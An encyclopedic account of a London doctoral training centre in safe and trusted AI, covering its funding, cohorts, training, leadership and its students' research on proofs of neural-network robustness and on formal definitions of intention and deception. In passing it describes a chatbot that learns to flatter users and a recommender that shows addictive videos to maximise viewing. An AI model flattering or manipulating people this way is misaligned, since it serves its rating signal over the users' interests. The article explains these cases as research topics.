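# The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI at King's College London and Imperial College London

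## What the centre is and how it trains its students

The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence (STAI CDT) is a four-year doctoral programme in London. King's College London leads it in partnership with Imperial College London. Its funding comes from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that distributes government research money. The centre took its first PhD students in autumn 2019 and its fifth cohort in October 2023. It trains them to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe and trustworthy, mainly through symbolic AI, a family of methods in which people write down a system's knowledge and behaviour in an explicit language such as logic.

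A Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) is a British way of organising the PhD in which a group of students is admitted each year and trained together while each works on a thesis. In the older arrangement, a student joins a supervisor and spends three or four years on one project, often with few fellow students. When UKRI invited applications for a later round of AI centres, it asked for at least ten students in each of five yearly cohorts, between 20 and 40 supervisors, a formal and assessed programme of taught courses, and projects that a student can finish within the funded period. It also asked for a way for students funded from elsewhere to share in the training. The King's centre predates that call but is organised in much the same way.

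The centre's public funding came from a £100 million UKRI investment in AI, which UKRI has since dated to 2018. King's College London announced in *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (21 February 2019) that it would lead one of the new centres, with about 65 students in five yearly cohorts, the first starting that September. The centre says industry has also committed more than £1 million.

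### Symbolic AI, neural networks and proof

Symbolic AI represents knowledge as statements that a person can read and a program can reason from. For example, a delivery planner might store the rules that a van cannot use a closed road and that a parcel counts as delivered once the van reaches the address, and then derive a route from them. A neural network is instead a large set of adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes on examples until the outputs are right. After training on many thousands of labelled photographs, a network can tell a stop sign from a speed limit sign, though nobody has written down what a stop sign looks like. The chatbots now in wide public use are neural networks.

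Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated property, called its specification, for every input or behaviour in a defined set. An engineer might prove that no sequence of button presses makes a lift move with its doors open. Testing can only check a sample of these sequences, while a proof covers them all, provided that the specification is right and the mathematical description matches the lift.

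AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Researchers today study it mostly on large neural models. A small example of misalignment is a chatbot that has learned to flatter people because they rated flattering answers highest during its training.

In 2019, King's College London gave two reasons for using symbolic methods. Because the model of the system is explicit, a researcher can verify it and then guarantee that solutions derived from it are safe and correct. Because the model is in a language that people understand, the system can also explain its reasons to a user, who can then judge whether to trust it. This is right, but the guarantee covers only what is in the model. If a delivery planner's map omits a low bridge, a provably correct route could still send a van into it. The argument also does not carry over directly to neural networks,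 which contain no such readable model. Proving anything about them takes separate techniques, and several of the centre's students have worked on those.

King's named six core research areas at the start, which give a fair idea of what symbolic AI covers. One was verification and testing. Another was logic, which is used to represent knowledge and reason with it. A third was planning, which means computing a course of action that reaches a goal and is "correct by construction". In argumentation and dialogue, a program sets out explicit arguments for and against a conclusion, so that a person can inspect them or join in the decision. Norms and provenance covers rules of conduct for software agents and records of where data came from. Human-oriented AI is about collaboration between people and machines.

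### The centre's definitions of safety and trust

The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI considers an AI system safe "when we can provide some assurance about the correctness of its behaviour". "Some assurance" could mean anything from a week of testing to a proof over every possible input. Behaviour can only be correct relative to a specification, and the definition does not require the specification to be a good one. A debt-collection system that does exactly what its owner specified may therefore be safe in the centre's sense and still ruin people. Alignment researchers would say that much of the difficulty lies in this gap between what someone specified and what they ought to have wanted.

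The centre's account of trust has changed. In December 2019, King's College London wrote in *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI* that a system is trusted when an ordinary user "can have confidence" in it and in how it reaches decisions. The centre now defines a trustworthy system instead, as one in which the average user can have "well-placed confidence".

The two added words matter because a survey can establish whether users have confidence in a system, but whether that confidence is well placed also depends on the system itself. Suppose that drivers come to rely on a navigation app because it explains each turn in a pleasant voice, while the app goes wrong as often as before. The designers of the voice have succeeded under the 2019 wording, since the app is more trusted. Under the current wording, the app is no more trustworthy, and the drivers are worse off because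 they rely on it more than its accuracy warrants. The earlier phrase "can have confidence" could be read charitably as "is entitled to confidence", in which case the revision only spells out the original intention. Either way, anyone who wants to show that a method makes AI more trustworthy in the present sense has to measure the system as well as its users.

The revision probably dates from 2022 or 2023. Meroño Peñuela (2021), a King's academic, still used the old definition in a call for applicants that November. By the spring of 2023, the centre's leaders were describing trusted AI in a funding bid as AI in which people have "well-placed confidence that AI decisions are appropriate and uphold societal values". King's College London still had the older wording on its Department of Informatics pages in February 2026.

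Over roughly the same years, the centre replaced the term "model-based AI" with "symbolic AI" but kept its description of the techniques, which it says provide "an explicit language for representing, analysing and reasoning about systems and their behaviours". A likely reason for the new term is that most people in the field now use "model" to mean a trained neural network, as in "language model", so "model-based" had come to suggest nearly the opposite of what the centre meant.

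### Studentships and cohorts

A studentship lasts four years and covers tuition fees, a tax-free stipend and an allowance for research costs and conferences. *Apply Now*, the centre's guidance for entry in October 2024, lists an expected stipend of £21,237 a year (UKRI's standard rate plus £2,000 for the cost of living in London) and a research allowance of at least £2,500 a year. Overseas students are eligible for the same award, including their higher fees, but may make up no more than 30 per cent of a cohort.

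Applicants normally need a first-class degree in computer science or a related discipline. They do not need prior publications, and they can apply without programming skills if they show enough technical knowledge of other kinds. They rank up to three projects from the supervisors' list, or propose their own, and write a research proposal of three to four pages on their first choice. Students register at the university that employs their main supervisor and receive their degree from it, but they can use the courses and facilities of both universities. Students can study part-time, at half time or more, but the centre warns that this is not compatible with a full-time job because part-time students must attend all of the compulsory group training.

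The centre accepts projects that use machine learning if applicants are explicit about "their symbolic components and how they enable safer and more trustworthy AI". Supervisors may not apply this condition strictly. The 2024 list had more than twenty projects, and some were clearly symbolic, such as the verification of autonomous agents in uncertain environments. Others involved protecting private data in neural networks, visualising the inner workings of large language models (the neural networks behind chatbots), or studying robotics and social justice. The summaries of these projects do not make clear what their symbolic component would be, so the centre's stated core is a poor guide to what any given student works on.

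The centre welcomed 11 students in October 2020 (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, 2020) and 14 two years later, slightly more than the dozen places it had advertised (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, 2022). Its fifth cohort had 20 (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, 2023). Those three intakes total 45, so if the centre kept to its plan of about 65, the 2019 and 2021 cohorts together had about 20 students. This estimate is rough because the welcome notices do not separate students funded by the centre from those with other funding. Three students from the first cohort joined the same research group at Imperial (SAIL, *Three new PhD students join the group!*, 2019). One of them, Patrick Henriksen, later became the centre's first graduate.

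Attendance at the annual retreat gives a lower bound on how many students the centre had at one time. According to the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *News* pages, 41 students came in July 2023, when there were four cohorts, and 52 came in July 2024, when there were five and the organisers had also invited affiliated students. These are PhD students who take part in the centre's training on money from another project or funder. The centre calls them "aligned" students, a term unrelated to AI alignment.

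### The training programme

Much of the common teaching falls in the first year. For the cohort that arrived in October 2020, the first semester began with training in equality, diversity and inclusion, followed by a five-part series on model-based techniques for safe and trusted AI. The students were also introduced to a group project that ran into the new year. In the second semester they met as a journal club to discuss research papers and took a course with Christine Aicardi in responsible research and innovation, which means asking, while research is still under way, whom its results may affect and what those people would say about it. Seminars and masterclasses ran alongside. Students take a set of compulsory core modules and choose further courses at King's or Imperial according to what their projects require.

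*PhD programme*, from the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, also lists training in the philosophy and ethics of AI, public engagement and what the centre calls an entrepreneurial mindset. Students can apply for funds to put on public engagement events, and the centre works with Science Gallery London to help them do so.

The most distinctive part of the first year is a compulsory group project, in which students investigate how research in model-based AI could make part of a partner organisation's operations safer or more trustworthy. The first cohort worked with the postal company Royal Mail. When a motorway closes, software can automatically suggest new routes for the vans, and the company wanted to know whether AI techniques and telemetry (data that vehicles send back as they travel) could make those suggestions more trustworthy (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, *STAI CDT Students Complete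 Group Project with Royal Mail*, 2020). Royal Mail staff came to King's to explain the details, and the students visited the company's delivery offices in Camden to discuss their work. After pandemic restrictions began, the students finished the project remotely and presented their findings to the company online.

Alexander Green, a senior data scientist at Royal Mail, praised "original research we wouldn't have had time to complete ourselves". Jazon Szabo, one of the students, valued seeing which problems a company spends its resources on. Both remarks come from the centre's own news item, and neither man had much reason to be critical. The students delivered a set of suggestions, and the centre did not report that Royal Mail changed its routing because of them. The project still looks like a good exercise in judging when confidence is well placed, because a driver who receives an unexplained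 change of route has to decide on the spot whether to follow it.

Later cohorts also had a hackathon, a short, intensive event at which teams work on problems that the centre devises with its industrial partners, and a "creativity sandpit", a workshop for generating research ideas. In April 2026 the centre held a three-day sandpit on AI safety in the communications sector. The centre describes internships as opportunities, and its staff advertise openings at partner organisations but do not guarantee places. Some students have found placements by other routes, including the Enrichment Scheme of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, which took two of the centre's students for 2023/24 and three for 2024/25.

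Two summer events bring together students from different years. The two-day retreat includes team building, tutorials and workshops, and students often run the workshops. In 2024, Peter Tisnikar and Lennart Wachowiak led one on large language models as decision makers. The summer school is also open to outsiders. In July 2021, a doctoral student from another centre attended three days of tutorials by academics and a session in which staff of the telecommunications company BT presented industrial applications (Miles, 2021, *Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence 2021*). The 2025 school, at Imperial, had more than 60 participants from Britain and abroad.

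### Leadership and the 2023 funding round

Michael Luck, a professor at King's and at that time executive dean of its Faculty of Natural and Mathematical Sciences, was the founding director. From Imperial, Alessio Lomuscio was founding deputy director and Francesca Toni was a founding co-director. The centre now lists all three as former members of its leadership team in *People*. King's College London introduces Elizabeth Black as the director in *Reimagining AI Futures*, and she held the post by November 2023.

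An independent advisory board of nine advises on the centre's direction. Most of its members are academics in neighbouring fields, including Anthony Hunter of University College London, Marina Jirotka of Oxford, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, and Tim Norman of Southampton, who directs another UKRI doctoral centre. David Aha comes from the US Naval Research Laboratory and Karl Hoods from the British government's business department, where he was chief information officer. No one on the list represents a company. Industry influences the centre through its partners, who helped design the training, sponsor some projects and set problems for the students.

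King's and Imperial tried to renew the programme in 2023, when UKRI held a new competition for AI centres. Black led the bid, called Safe, Trusted and Responsible Artificial Intelligence (STaR-AI). She and her colleagues kept the argument for symbolic methods but widened the plan. Graduates would have expertise in symbolic AI, data-driven AI such as neural networks, and hybrids that use each to offset the other's weaknesses. Social science, law and philosophy would complement the technical courses, and students without a computing background would have their own training plans. The bid was one of 32 outlines that UKRI (2023) invited to the final stage after panel meetings in April.

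STaR-AI was not among the 12 centres for which UKRI announced £117 million on the eve of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Imperial won a centre for digital healthcare. The award closest to the subject of the King's programme went to York, for a centre in the "lifelong safety assurance" of autonomous systems. *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of AI experts established at York* (University of York, 2023) describes work on increasingly autonomous systems in changing and uncertain conditions, involving philosophers, lawyers and social scientists as well as engineers. The King's centre puts more emphasis on proofs about a system, which may no longer apply if developers retrain it, whereas the York group intends to keep assessing systems after they go into use.

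The reviewers had to judge STaR-AI as a plan, so the result was not a verdict on the centre's first five years. UKRI had already announced that existing centres would compete with new ones under the same criteria, and that it would give reviewers no information about existing centres.

Without a renewal, the October 2023 cohort was the last that the original grant was to support. Full-time students in that cohort reach the end of their four-year studentships in autumn 2027. The centre recruited once more, for October 2024, but only affiliated students and only at King's. It offered at least four places, of which three or more had ordinary four-year funding and one was a joint award from BT and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a part of UKRI. The joint award was open only to home students and offered an extra £2,000 a year and the chance of a work placement at BT. The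 centre says affiliated students have almost the same experience as the others, because they belong to the cohort and have to join in its training. Affiliation has kept the community going for a while after the money for new places ran out, and the centre still held its annual showcase in June 2026.

New applicants at King's now apply to the King's Prize Doctoral Programme in Safe, Trusted and Responsible Artificial Intelligence, which takes its title from the unsuccessful bid. King's describes the programme as "building on the success" of the UKRI centre, but Imperial is not a partner. The departments of Informatics and Digital Humanities and the law school provide the teaching. The programme description no longer mentions symbolic AI, although possible projects still include new verification techniques for certifying the safety of AI systems. Other projects concern collaboration between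 people and AI, or the effect of AI on work. The study of how AI affects the people around it was one strand of the original centre's training and is now about half of the new programme's subject.

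## Mathematical proofs about neural networks

A neural network contains no readable rules, so proving something about it requires reasoning about the arithmetic it performs. Patrick Henriksen and Benedikt Brückner have both done this in their doctoral research with Alessio Lomuscio at Imperial. Their proofs concern robustness, meaning that a model's output stays correct when its input changes within stated limits.

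Networks often lack this property. A change too slight for a person to notice can make a network classify a photograph differently. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example.

### The property to prove

An image classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. Let x be a photograph whose correct class is c, and let ε (epsilon) be the largest amount by which the brightness of any pixel may change. The network is locally robust at x if, for every image x′ within ε of x and every other class t,

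score of c at x′ > score of t at x′.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2020) uses essentially this definition. A single image x′ that breaks the inequality is a counterexample, which proves that the network does not meet the definition.

A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, has to deal with all the images together because there are too many to check one at a time. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of test images, has 784 pixels. If each pixel may become one level brighter, become one level darker or stay the same, there are 3^784 images to check, a number with 375 digits.

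A verifier is sound if it never reports a fragile network as robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question. In practice users set a time limit, so a complete verifier can still stop without an answer.

### A proof worked by hand

Most of the networks in this work consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each ReLU computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If every unit output z even when it was negative, the whole network would be one linear formula, and finding its largest value would be easy.

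Take a network with one input and two ReLUs:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1.

The claim to prove is that f(x) is always below 0.6. This is clear from the graph of f, which rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls. But a verifier cannot draw the graph of a network with thousands of inputs, so it has to work with bounds.

Interval bounds, which track the range of each number through the network, take the least computation. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. Taking ReLU(x) at its highest and ReLU(x − 0.5) at its lowest gives an upper bound of 1 − 2 × 0 = 1. This is above 0.6, so the proof fails. The bound is loose because the method doesn't track which x each value came from, so it combines values that can't occur together. ReLU(x) equals 1 only when x = 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) is then 0.5.

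Linear relaxation keeps x in the formulas. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If z runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, the lines that Henriksen and Lomuscio use are

lower line: u/(u − l) × z

upper line: u/(u − l) × (z − l).

For ReLU(x), l is −1 and u is 1, so the upper line is 0.5(x + 1). For ReLU(x − 0.5), z runs from −1.5 to 0.5, so the lower line is 0.25(x − 0.5). An upper bound on f needs the upper line for ReLU(x), which f adds, and the lower line for ReLU(x − 0.5), which f subtracts:

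f(x) ≤ 0.5(x + 1) − 2 × 0.25(x − 0.5) = 0.75.

The terms in x cancel, leaving 0.75 everywhere. This improves on 1 but still fails to prove the claim.

Branch and bound divides the problem into cases in which the lines fit more closely. A natural place to divide is at the kink of a ReLU, here x = 0. When x is between −1 and 0, both ReLUs output 0, so f(x) = 0. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is exactly x and needs no approximation. In ReLU(x − 0.5), z now runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so the lower line becomes 0.5(x − 0.5), and

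f(x) ≤ x − 2 × 0.5(x − 0.5) = 0.5.

Every x belongs to one of the two cases, so f never exceeds 0.5, which proves the claim. If the claim had been that f stays below 0.45, no amount of splitting would have proved it, because x = 0.5 would have been a counterexample.

Researchers proposed proofs for networks with a single hidden layer as early as 2001. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), Rudy Bunel and colleagues presented branch and bound as a general framework and showed that it included leading verification methods as special cases. Much of the research since then has tried to improve bounds and reduce the number of splits.

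### Henriksen's verifier

Henriksen and Lomuscio's program VeriNet first computes linear bounds on the whole network. It passes them to a standard solver, which looks for an input that the bounds would allow the network to misclassify. If the solver shows that none exists, the network is robust at that image. Otherwise VeriNet runs the solver's candidate through the real network. Often the candidate is an artefact of the approximation. In the example above, the relaxed bound of 0.75 would admit x = 0.2 as a violation, though f(0.2) is only 0.2. VeriNet then searches nearby for a genuine counterexample, adjusting the image step by step to lower the score of the correct class relative to a wrong one. If this search fails, it splits a unit and repeats the procedure in each branch.

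The program chooses the unit whose approximation error most affects the final scores. Neurify, an earlier verifier, worked through the network layer by layer instead.

On three small MNIST networks with 48 to 1,024 ReLUs, VeriNet proved most of the harder robust cases about ten times faster than Neurify. It found every counterexample in under a second, while Neurify reached the one-hour time limit on several. VeriNet had to split a unit for only one of these fragile cases, so this result is almost entirely due to its local search. Showing that a network is fragile requires only one counterexample and usually takes much less computation than showing that it is robust.

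The largest network in the paper had 56,384 ReLUs and classified small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection with 85.56 per cent accuracy. Henriksen and Lomuscio believed it was the largest network that a complete method had verified. They tested 50 images at each value of ε and gave VeriNet an hour for each image.

| Largest change per pixel (ε) | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
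|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 43 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 37 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 13 | 37 |
| 1 | 0 | 23 | 27 |

These values of ε appear to be on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. If so, the 49 proofs in the first row cover changes of a twentieth of one level, which is finer than an ordinary image file can store. None of the proofs covers a change of a full level (ε = 1), partly because the network was demonstrably fragile on 23 of the 50 images at that value and partly because the method ran out of time on the other 27.

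Splitting a ReLU at zero removes its approximation error, so splitting all N of them makes the analysis exact. Henriksen and Lomuscio use this to show that VeriNet is complete for ReLU networks. However, splitting them all can take 2^N branches, and for 56,384 units that number has almost 17,000 digits. VeriNet also handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, but splitting never makes these exactly linear, so for them the method is sound and incomplete.

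Another limitation is that the proof treats the network's numbers as exact, while computers round them. Henriksen and Lomuscio acknowledge that VeriNet is not sound with respect to this rounding, but say they know of no case in which it had caused a wrong answer about robustness. A computer-generated proof also depends on the program that generated it, and they found a bug in Neurify that could have produced incorrect results on some networks.

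Henriksen had already developed such an algorithm in his 2019 master's thesis at Imperial, *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, which has the same title as the conference paper. The centre therefore helped to fund and extend work he had begun before his doctorate. In *DEEPSPLIT* (2021), Henriksen and Lomuscio improved the choice of which unit to split by also estimating how a split tightens the bounds on later units. They reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times.

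Other groups are still finding gains of this sort. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a method that searches the more promising branches first and reports speed-ups of up to 24.7 times on CIFAR-10 problems. Such gains can allow many proofs to finish that would otherwise just miss the time limit. In the worst case, though, each additional split doubles the work, so a program that runs 24.7 times faster can make fewer than five more splits in the same time.

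### Tighter bounds

Better bounds reduce the need to split. The tightest linear enclosure of a single ReLU is a triangle, but even the best enclosure of each unit separately can give a poor bound on the network, because it doesn't capture how the units vary together. In *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (2023), Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio use a semidefinite relaxation to recover some of this information. Jianglin Lan of the University of Glasgow is the first author, and the centre funded Brückner's part.

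Their method starts from three conditions that describe a ReLU with input z and output y exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0.

The equation forces y to be either 0 or z, but it multiplies unknowns together, which makes the problem hard. A semidefinite relaxation puts all the products of unknowns into a matrix and treats the entries as new unknowns. It then requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, as every matrix of actual products is. Some other matrices also meet this condition, so a gap remains between the approximation and the real network.

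Lan and colleagues narrow the gap with extra constraints, then narrow it further by splitting. In a typical constraint, a quantity s should equal t². The relaxation allows any s between the parabola and the straight line joining its two ends. If t runs from −1 to 2, the line is at most 2.25 above the parabola. Splitting the range in half reduces the largest gap to about 0.56 in each half.

They tested the method on seven small networks, using 100 images for each. The four results below show both its strength and its drawback. The column for attacks gives the number of images on which a standard attack failed, which is the most that any sound verifier could prove robust. β-CROWN is a leading verifier that uses linear bounds and branching.

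| Network | Attack failed | Proved by linear relaxation alone | Proved by β-CROWN (seconds per image) | Proved by semidefinite branch and bound (seconds per image) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 hidden layers of 100 units | 91 | 0 | 78 (238) | 80 (1,379) |
| MNIST, 5 hidden layers of 200 units | 96 | 3 | 84 (190) | 93 (3,875) |
| MNIST, 8 hidden layers of 100 units | 86 | 1 | 69 (461) | 47 (625) |
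| CIFAR-10, 2 hidden layers of 20 units | 20 | 0 | 17 (0.3) | 18 (5,315) |

On the network with 200 units per layer, the semidefinite method proved nine more images robust than β-CROWN did, and came within three of the ceiling. It did much worse on the deepest network, probably because, according to earlier theory, semidefinite relaxations can be exact for one hidden layer but become loose over several.

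Lan and colleagues are generous in describing their method's running time as competitive. On a network with 40 hidden units, the method proved one more image robust than β-CROWN did, but it took almost an hour and a half per image, compared with a third of a second for β-CROWN. β-CROWN had the advantage of a graphics processor, but that cannot account for a difference this large. The method looks most useful for small networks when each additional proof is worth a long wait.

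*Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* (Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, 2022) presents an earlier semidefinite method from Imperial. Its tight bounds raised the proportion of cases certified from 0 to 82 per cent on larger MNIST networks, with about 10,000 units.

### Networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also design a network to be easier to verify. *Verification-friendly Networks*, a paper by Henriksen, Francesco Leofante and Lomuscio presented at the IJCNN conference in 2023, recommends replacing ordinary ReLUs with parametric ones. A parametric ReLU outputs its input z when z is positive and a × z when z is negative, where training sets the slope a. In an ordinary ReLU, a is fixed at 0.

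The slope a affects how closely straight lines fit the curve. For z between −1 and 1, the line joining the two ends of the curve passes (1 − a)/2 above the kink. That is 0.5 for an ordinary ReLU, 0.25 if a is one half, and 0 if a is 1. At a = 1, however, the unit is linear, and a network of linear units can compute only linear functions. The method therefore adds a term to the training objective that favours slopes with a small approximation error, while the rest of the objective keeps the network accurate. Leofante and Henriksen told SAIL, their research group, that developers could combine the method with training on adversarial examples.

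An abstract from 2022 reports that verification took about a tenth of the computation and timed out in 30 to 100 per cent fewer cases, without loss of accuracy. This is as large a gain as a new generation of verifier might bring. But it requires retraining the network, so it would not help a regulator examining a finished product. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023) pursue the same aim in *VNN*, because the approximations in verifiers often leave the analysis inconclusive.

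Robust training uses the bounds during training. At each step, the program computes an upper limit on the harm that any permitted change to the image could do, and adjusts the network to reduce both this limit and the network's ordinary errors. *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2023) applies this method to bias fields, which are smooth changes in brightness across an image, such as those caused by sunlight on one side of a scene or by imperfections in an MRI scanner.

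They model a bias field by multiplying each pixel's brightness by a polynomial in the pixel's position. In their experiments, the polynomial has 16 coefficients. An extra layer at the front of the network turns the coefficients into the altered image, so the analysis varies 16 numbers instead of thousands of pixels. Henriksen and colleagues in London and Munich had introduced a similar encoding for verification in *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers*.

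The leading method of robust training relied partly on interval bounds, which work poorly for bias fields. Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that, when the overall brightness changes, interval bounds are as loose as if every pixel could change independently. The intervals in the worked example had the same defect, because they combined values that no single x could produce. Henriksen and Lomuscio replaced interval bounds with bounds that keep the original inputs in the formulas.

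The new method greatly improved provable robustness on a CIFAR-10 network with 2.5 million parameters (adjustable numbers). After ordinary training, the network classified 82.9 per cent of test images correctly, but under the widest range of bias fields in the experiment, the bounds could not prove it robust on any image. At best, interval-based training made it provably robust on 35.2 per cent of images, and accuracy fell to 46.3 per cent. The new method's best result was 66.1 per cent provably robust, with 76.6 per cent accuracy. The method was also used to train a network with 17 million parameters that sorted brain scans by type of tumour. That network was provably robust on 96.6 per cent of scans, and its accuracy was 97.4 per cent, almost the same as after ordinary training.

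Some images may have been robust despite the score of zero after ordinary training, because Henriksen and Lomuscio certified the networks with quick bounds and no branching, which can miss robust images. They also scored all the networks with the kind of bounds that their own method trains against, which favours their networks in the comparison. Every image that the bounds certify is still proven robust.

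The new method makes training slower. On the medium-sized CIFAR-10 network, one pass through the training data took about 30 seconds with ordinary training and between 253 and 273 seconds with the new method. On a larger network, with 17 million parameters, the time rose from 31 to 703 seconds.

Robust training also works for models other than neural networks. XGBoost is a widely used program that builds a prediction by adding up the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of threshold tests, such as whether a flat is larger than 80 square metres. An attacker who can slightly alter the recorded size can push a flat of 79.9 square metres across the threshold and change its predicted price. In *Learning Robust XGBoost Ensembles for Regression Tasks*, Sharma, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025) take such attacks into account when choosing the tests. They derive a formula for an upper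 bound on the loss under attack. The program can evaluate this formula in constant time, so it can compare many possible tests quickly.

Sharma and colleagues report models up to 44 per cent more robust than the best previous ones, and 113 per cent more robust than ordinary XGBoost, against attacks of radius 0.05. Both figures are relative, so they do not measure how far an attacker could still move a prediction. A bound used to guide training is also different from a proof about the finished model.

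### The size of network that verifiers handle

In his STAI CDT student profile, *Benedikt Brückner*, Brückner wrote that problems of scale made it "impossible to verify large state-of-the-art neural networks". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual competition among verifiers, which is the best guide to how far this has changed. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earned nothing if it ran out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The tools ran on rented cloud machines with at most one graphics processor, and the time limits for each set of problems added up to no more than six hours. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound.

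The competition's 25 sets of problems involved networks ranging from 100 parameters to 138 million. A tool could score without settling every question about these networks, and the number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty. The largest network was an image classifier, and some of the questions about it allowed only one pixel to change. Another set included a network with 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can divide up the input range instead of splitting thousands of units.

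Ordinary image classifiers with thousands of inputs are a better test of progress since VeriNet. The competition's regular track included only sets of problems that at least half the participants had voted for. Its networks for the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet collections had between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. Verifiers in 2025 could thus attempt robustness proofs on colour-image networks with a few million parameters, though this shows only what the participants were willing to try.

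Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are harder to verify. The α,β-CROWN team contributed two transformers that classify CIFAR-10 images, but had to simplify them first. The transformers had two or three layers, between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, and an accuracy of about 60 per cent. Large language models have billions of parameters. Faster hardware will not make up for that difference in size as long as the computation needed for an exact proof can double with each added unit.

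Some tools handle larger networks by giving weaker guarantees. NNV, which came fifth, includes a method that copes better with large networks but gives only a probabilistic guarantee. This may still be useful, but it doesn't rule out every counterexample. Another approach is to verify a runtime shield, a separate program that blocks unsafe actions, instead of the network itself.

### Writing the specification

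Someone has to write the required property as a formula before a verifier can check it. This is feasible when the inputs and outputs have a physical meaning. One set of problems in VNN-COMP uses networks that predict how to run an electricity grid. The specification limits how far their predictions may violate the balance of power at each junction or the capacity of each line. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components. Some of its specifications require the estimate to fall in an expected range whenever the sensor readings fall in certain ranges.

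Nobody can write a comparable formula for "this photograph shows a stop sign". The substitute is local robustness, which requires the network to give the same answer for every image close to a photograph whose correct class is already known. A network that answered "stop sign" to every picture would be robust around every stop sign, which is why Henriksen and Lomuscio report accuracy alongside certified robustness. For a new photograph, a verifier can show that the network's answer is stable, but not whether it is right.

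People also choose which changes a proof covers. A proof for small, independent changes to each pixel does not cover snow on the sign or a shadow across half of it. The work on bias fields is valuable partly because it brings the specification closer to what happens in real cameras. It still covers only smooth changes within the chosen range, so it does not cover snow.

Sometimes part of the specification is a neural network. In one VNN-COMP problem, a network generates pictures of a vehicle ahead at a requested distance, and the specification uses a second network to estimate the distance in the picture. A proof shows that the two networks agree within a margin, but they could both be wrong about the distance.

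Ekaterina Komendantskaya of Heriot-Watt University and Guy Katz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem have led a project on what an Imperial College London page calls "the problem of the missing spec". They set out to formalise a wider range of properties for networks in autonomous systems, because it is hard to guarantee that a network has no bugs without a clear specification. The problem is worse for language models. A developer may want to prove that a chatbot never deceives its users, but a verifier cannot begin until someone has defined deception in mathematical terms. Proposals to guarantee the safety of advanced AI depend on properties of this kind.

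## Formal definitions of intention, deception and values

Francis Rhys Ward and Matt MacDermott joined the centre in 2020 and 2021 respectively and worked at Imperial. They and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind wrote several papers that define mathematically what it means for a machine to intend an outcome, deceive someone and pursue a goal. Other students have used formal methods to study human values and how AI systems exploit badly written objectives. Alignment researchers also study all of these topics.

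### Causal influence diagrams

Ward and MacDermott state their definitions using causal influence diagrams, which represent a decision with three types of node. Circles are chance variables, such as the weather. Squares are decisions, and diamonds are utilities, which measure how well things turn out for the agent. A solid arrow means one variable influences another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

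*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a program that recommends videos. The user's taste is a chance node, comedy or drama with equal probability. The decision is whether to show a comedy, a drama or something addictive. Whether the user watches is another chance node, with arrows from the taste and the decision, because the user watches anything addictive and anything that suits their taste. The utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. A dotted arrow runs from the taste to the decision because the program has inferred the taste from past viewing.

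Every node except the decision has a formula or a table of probabilities. The agent makes the decision by following a policy, a rule for what to do given what it knows. In this example, two policies achieve the maximum utility of 1. One matches the user's taste, and the other always shows something addictive.

Researchers can also intervene on a diagram by replacing the rule for one node and working out what follows. If they replace the user with someone who is not tempted by addictive videos, only the policy of matching tastes still earns 1.

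### Intention

Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Under Ward and MacDermott's definition, whether Bob intended an outcome depends on whether he would still light the fire if that outcome were going to happen anyway. He intended to get the insurance money, because he would have no reason to light the fire if the money were already coming. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would light the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed some other way.

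In the formal version, an agent follows a policy π and could have followed another policy π′. It intentionally causes a set of outcomes Y if

average utility of π ≤ average utility of π′ with Y held fixed.

Holding Y fixed means giving each outcome the value it would have had under π. The definition does this only in certain settings. A setting is one complete draw of the chance factors, such as "this user likes drama". No smaller set of outcomes or settings may satisfy the inequality, which excludes irrelevant side effects.

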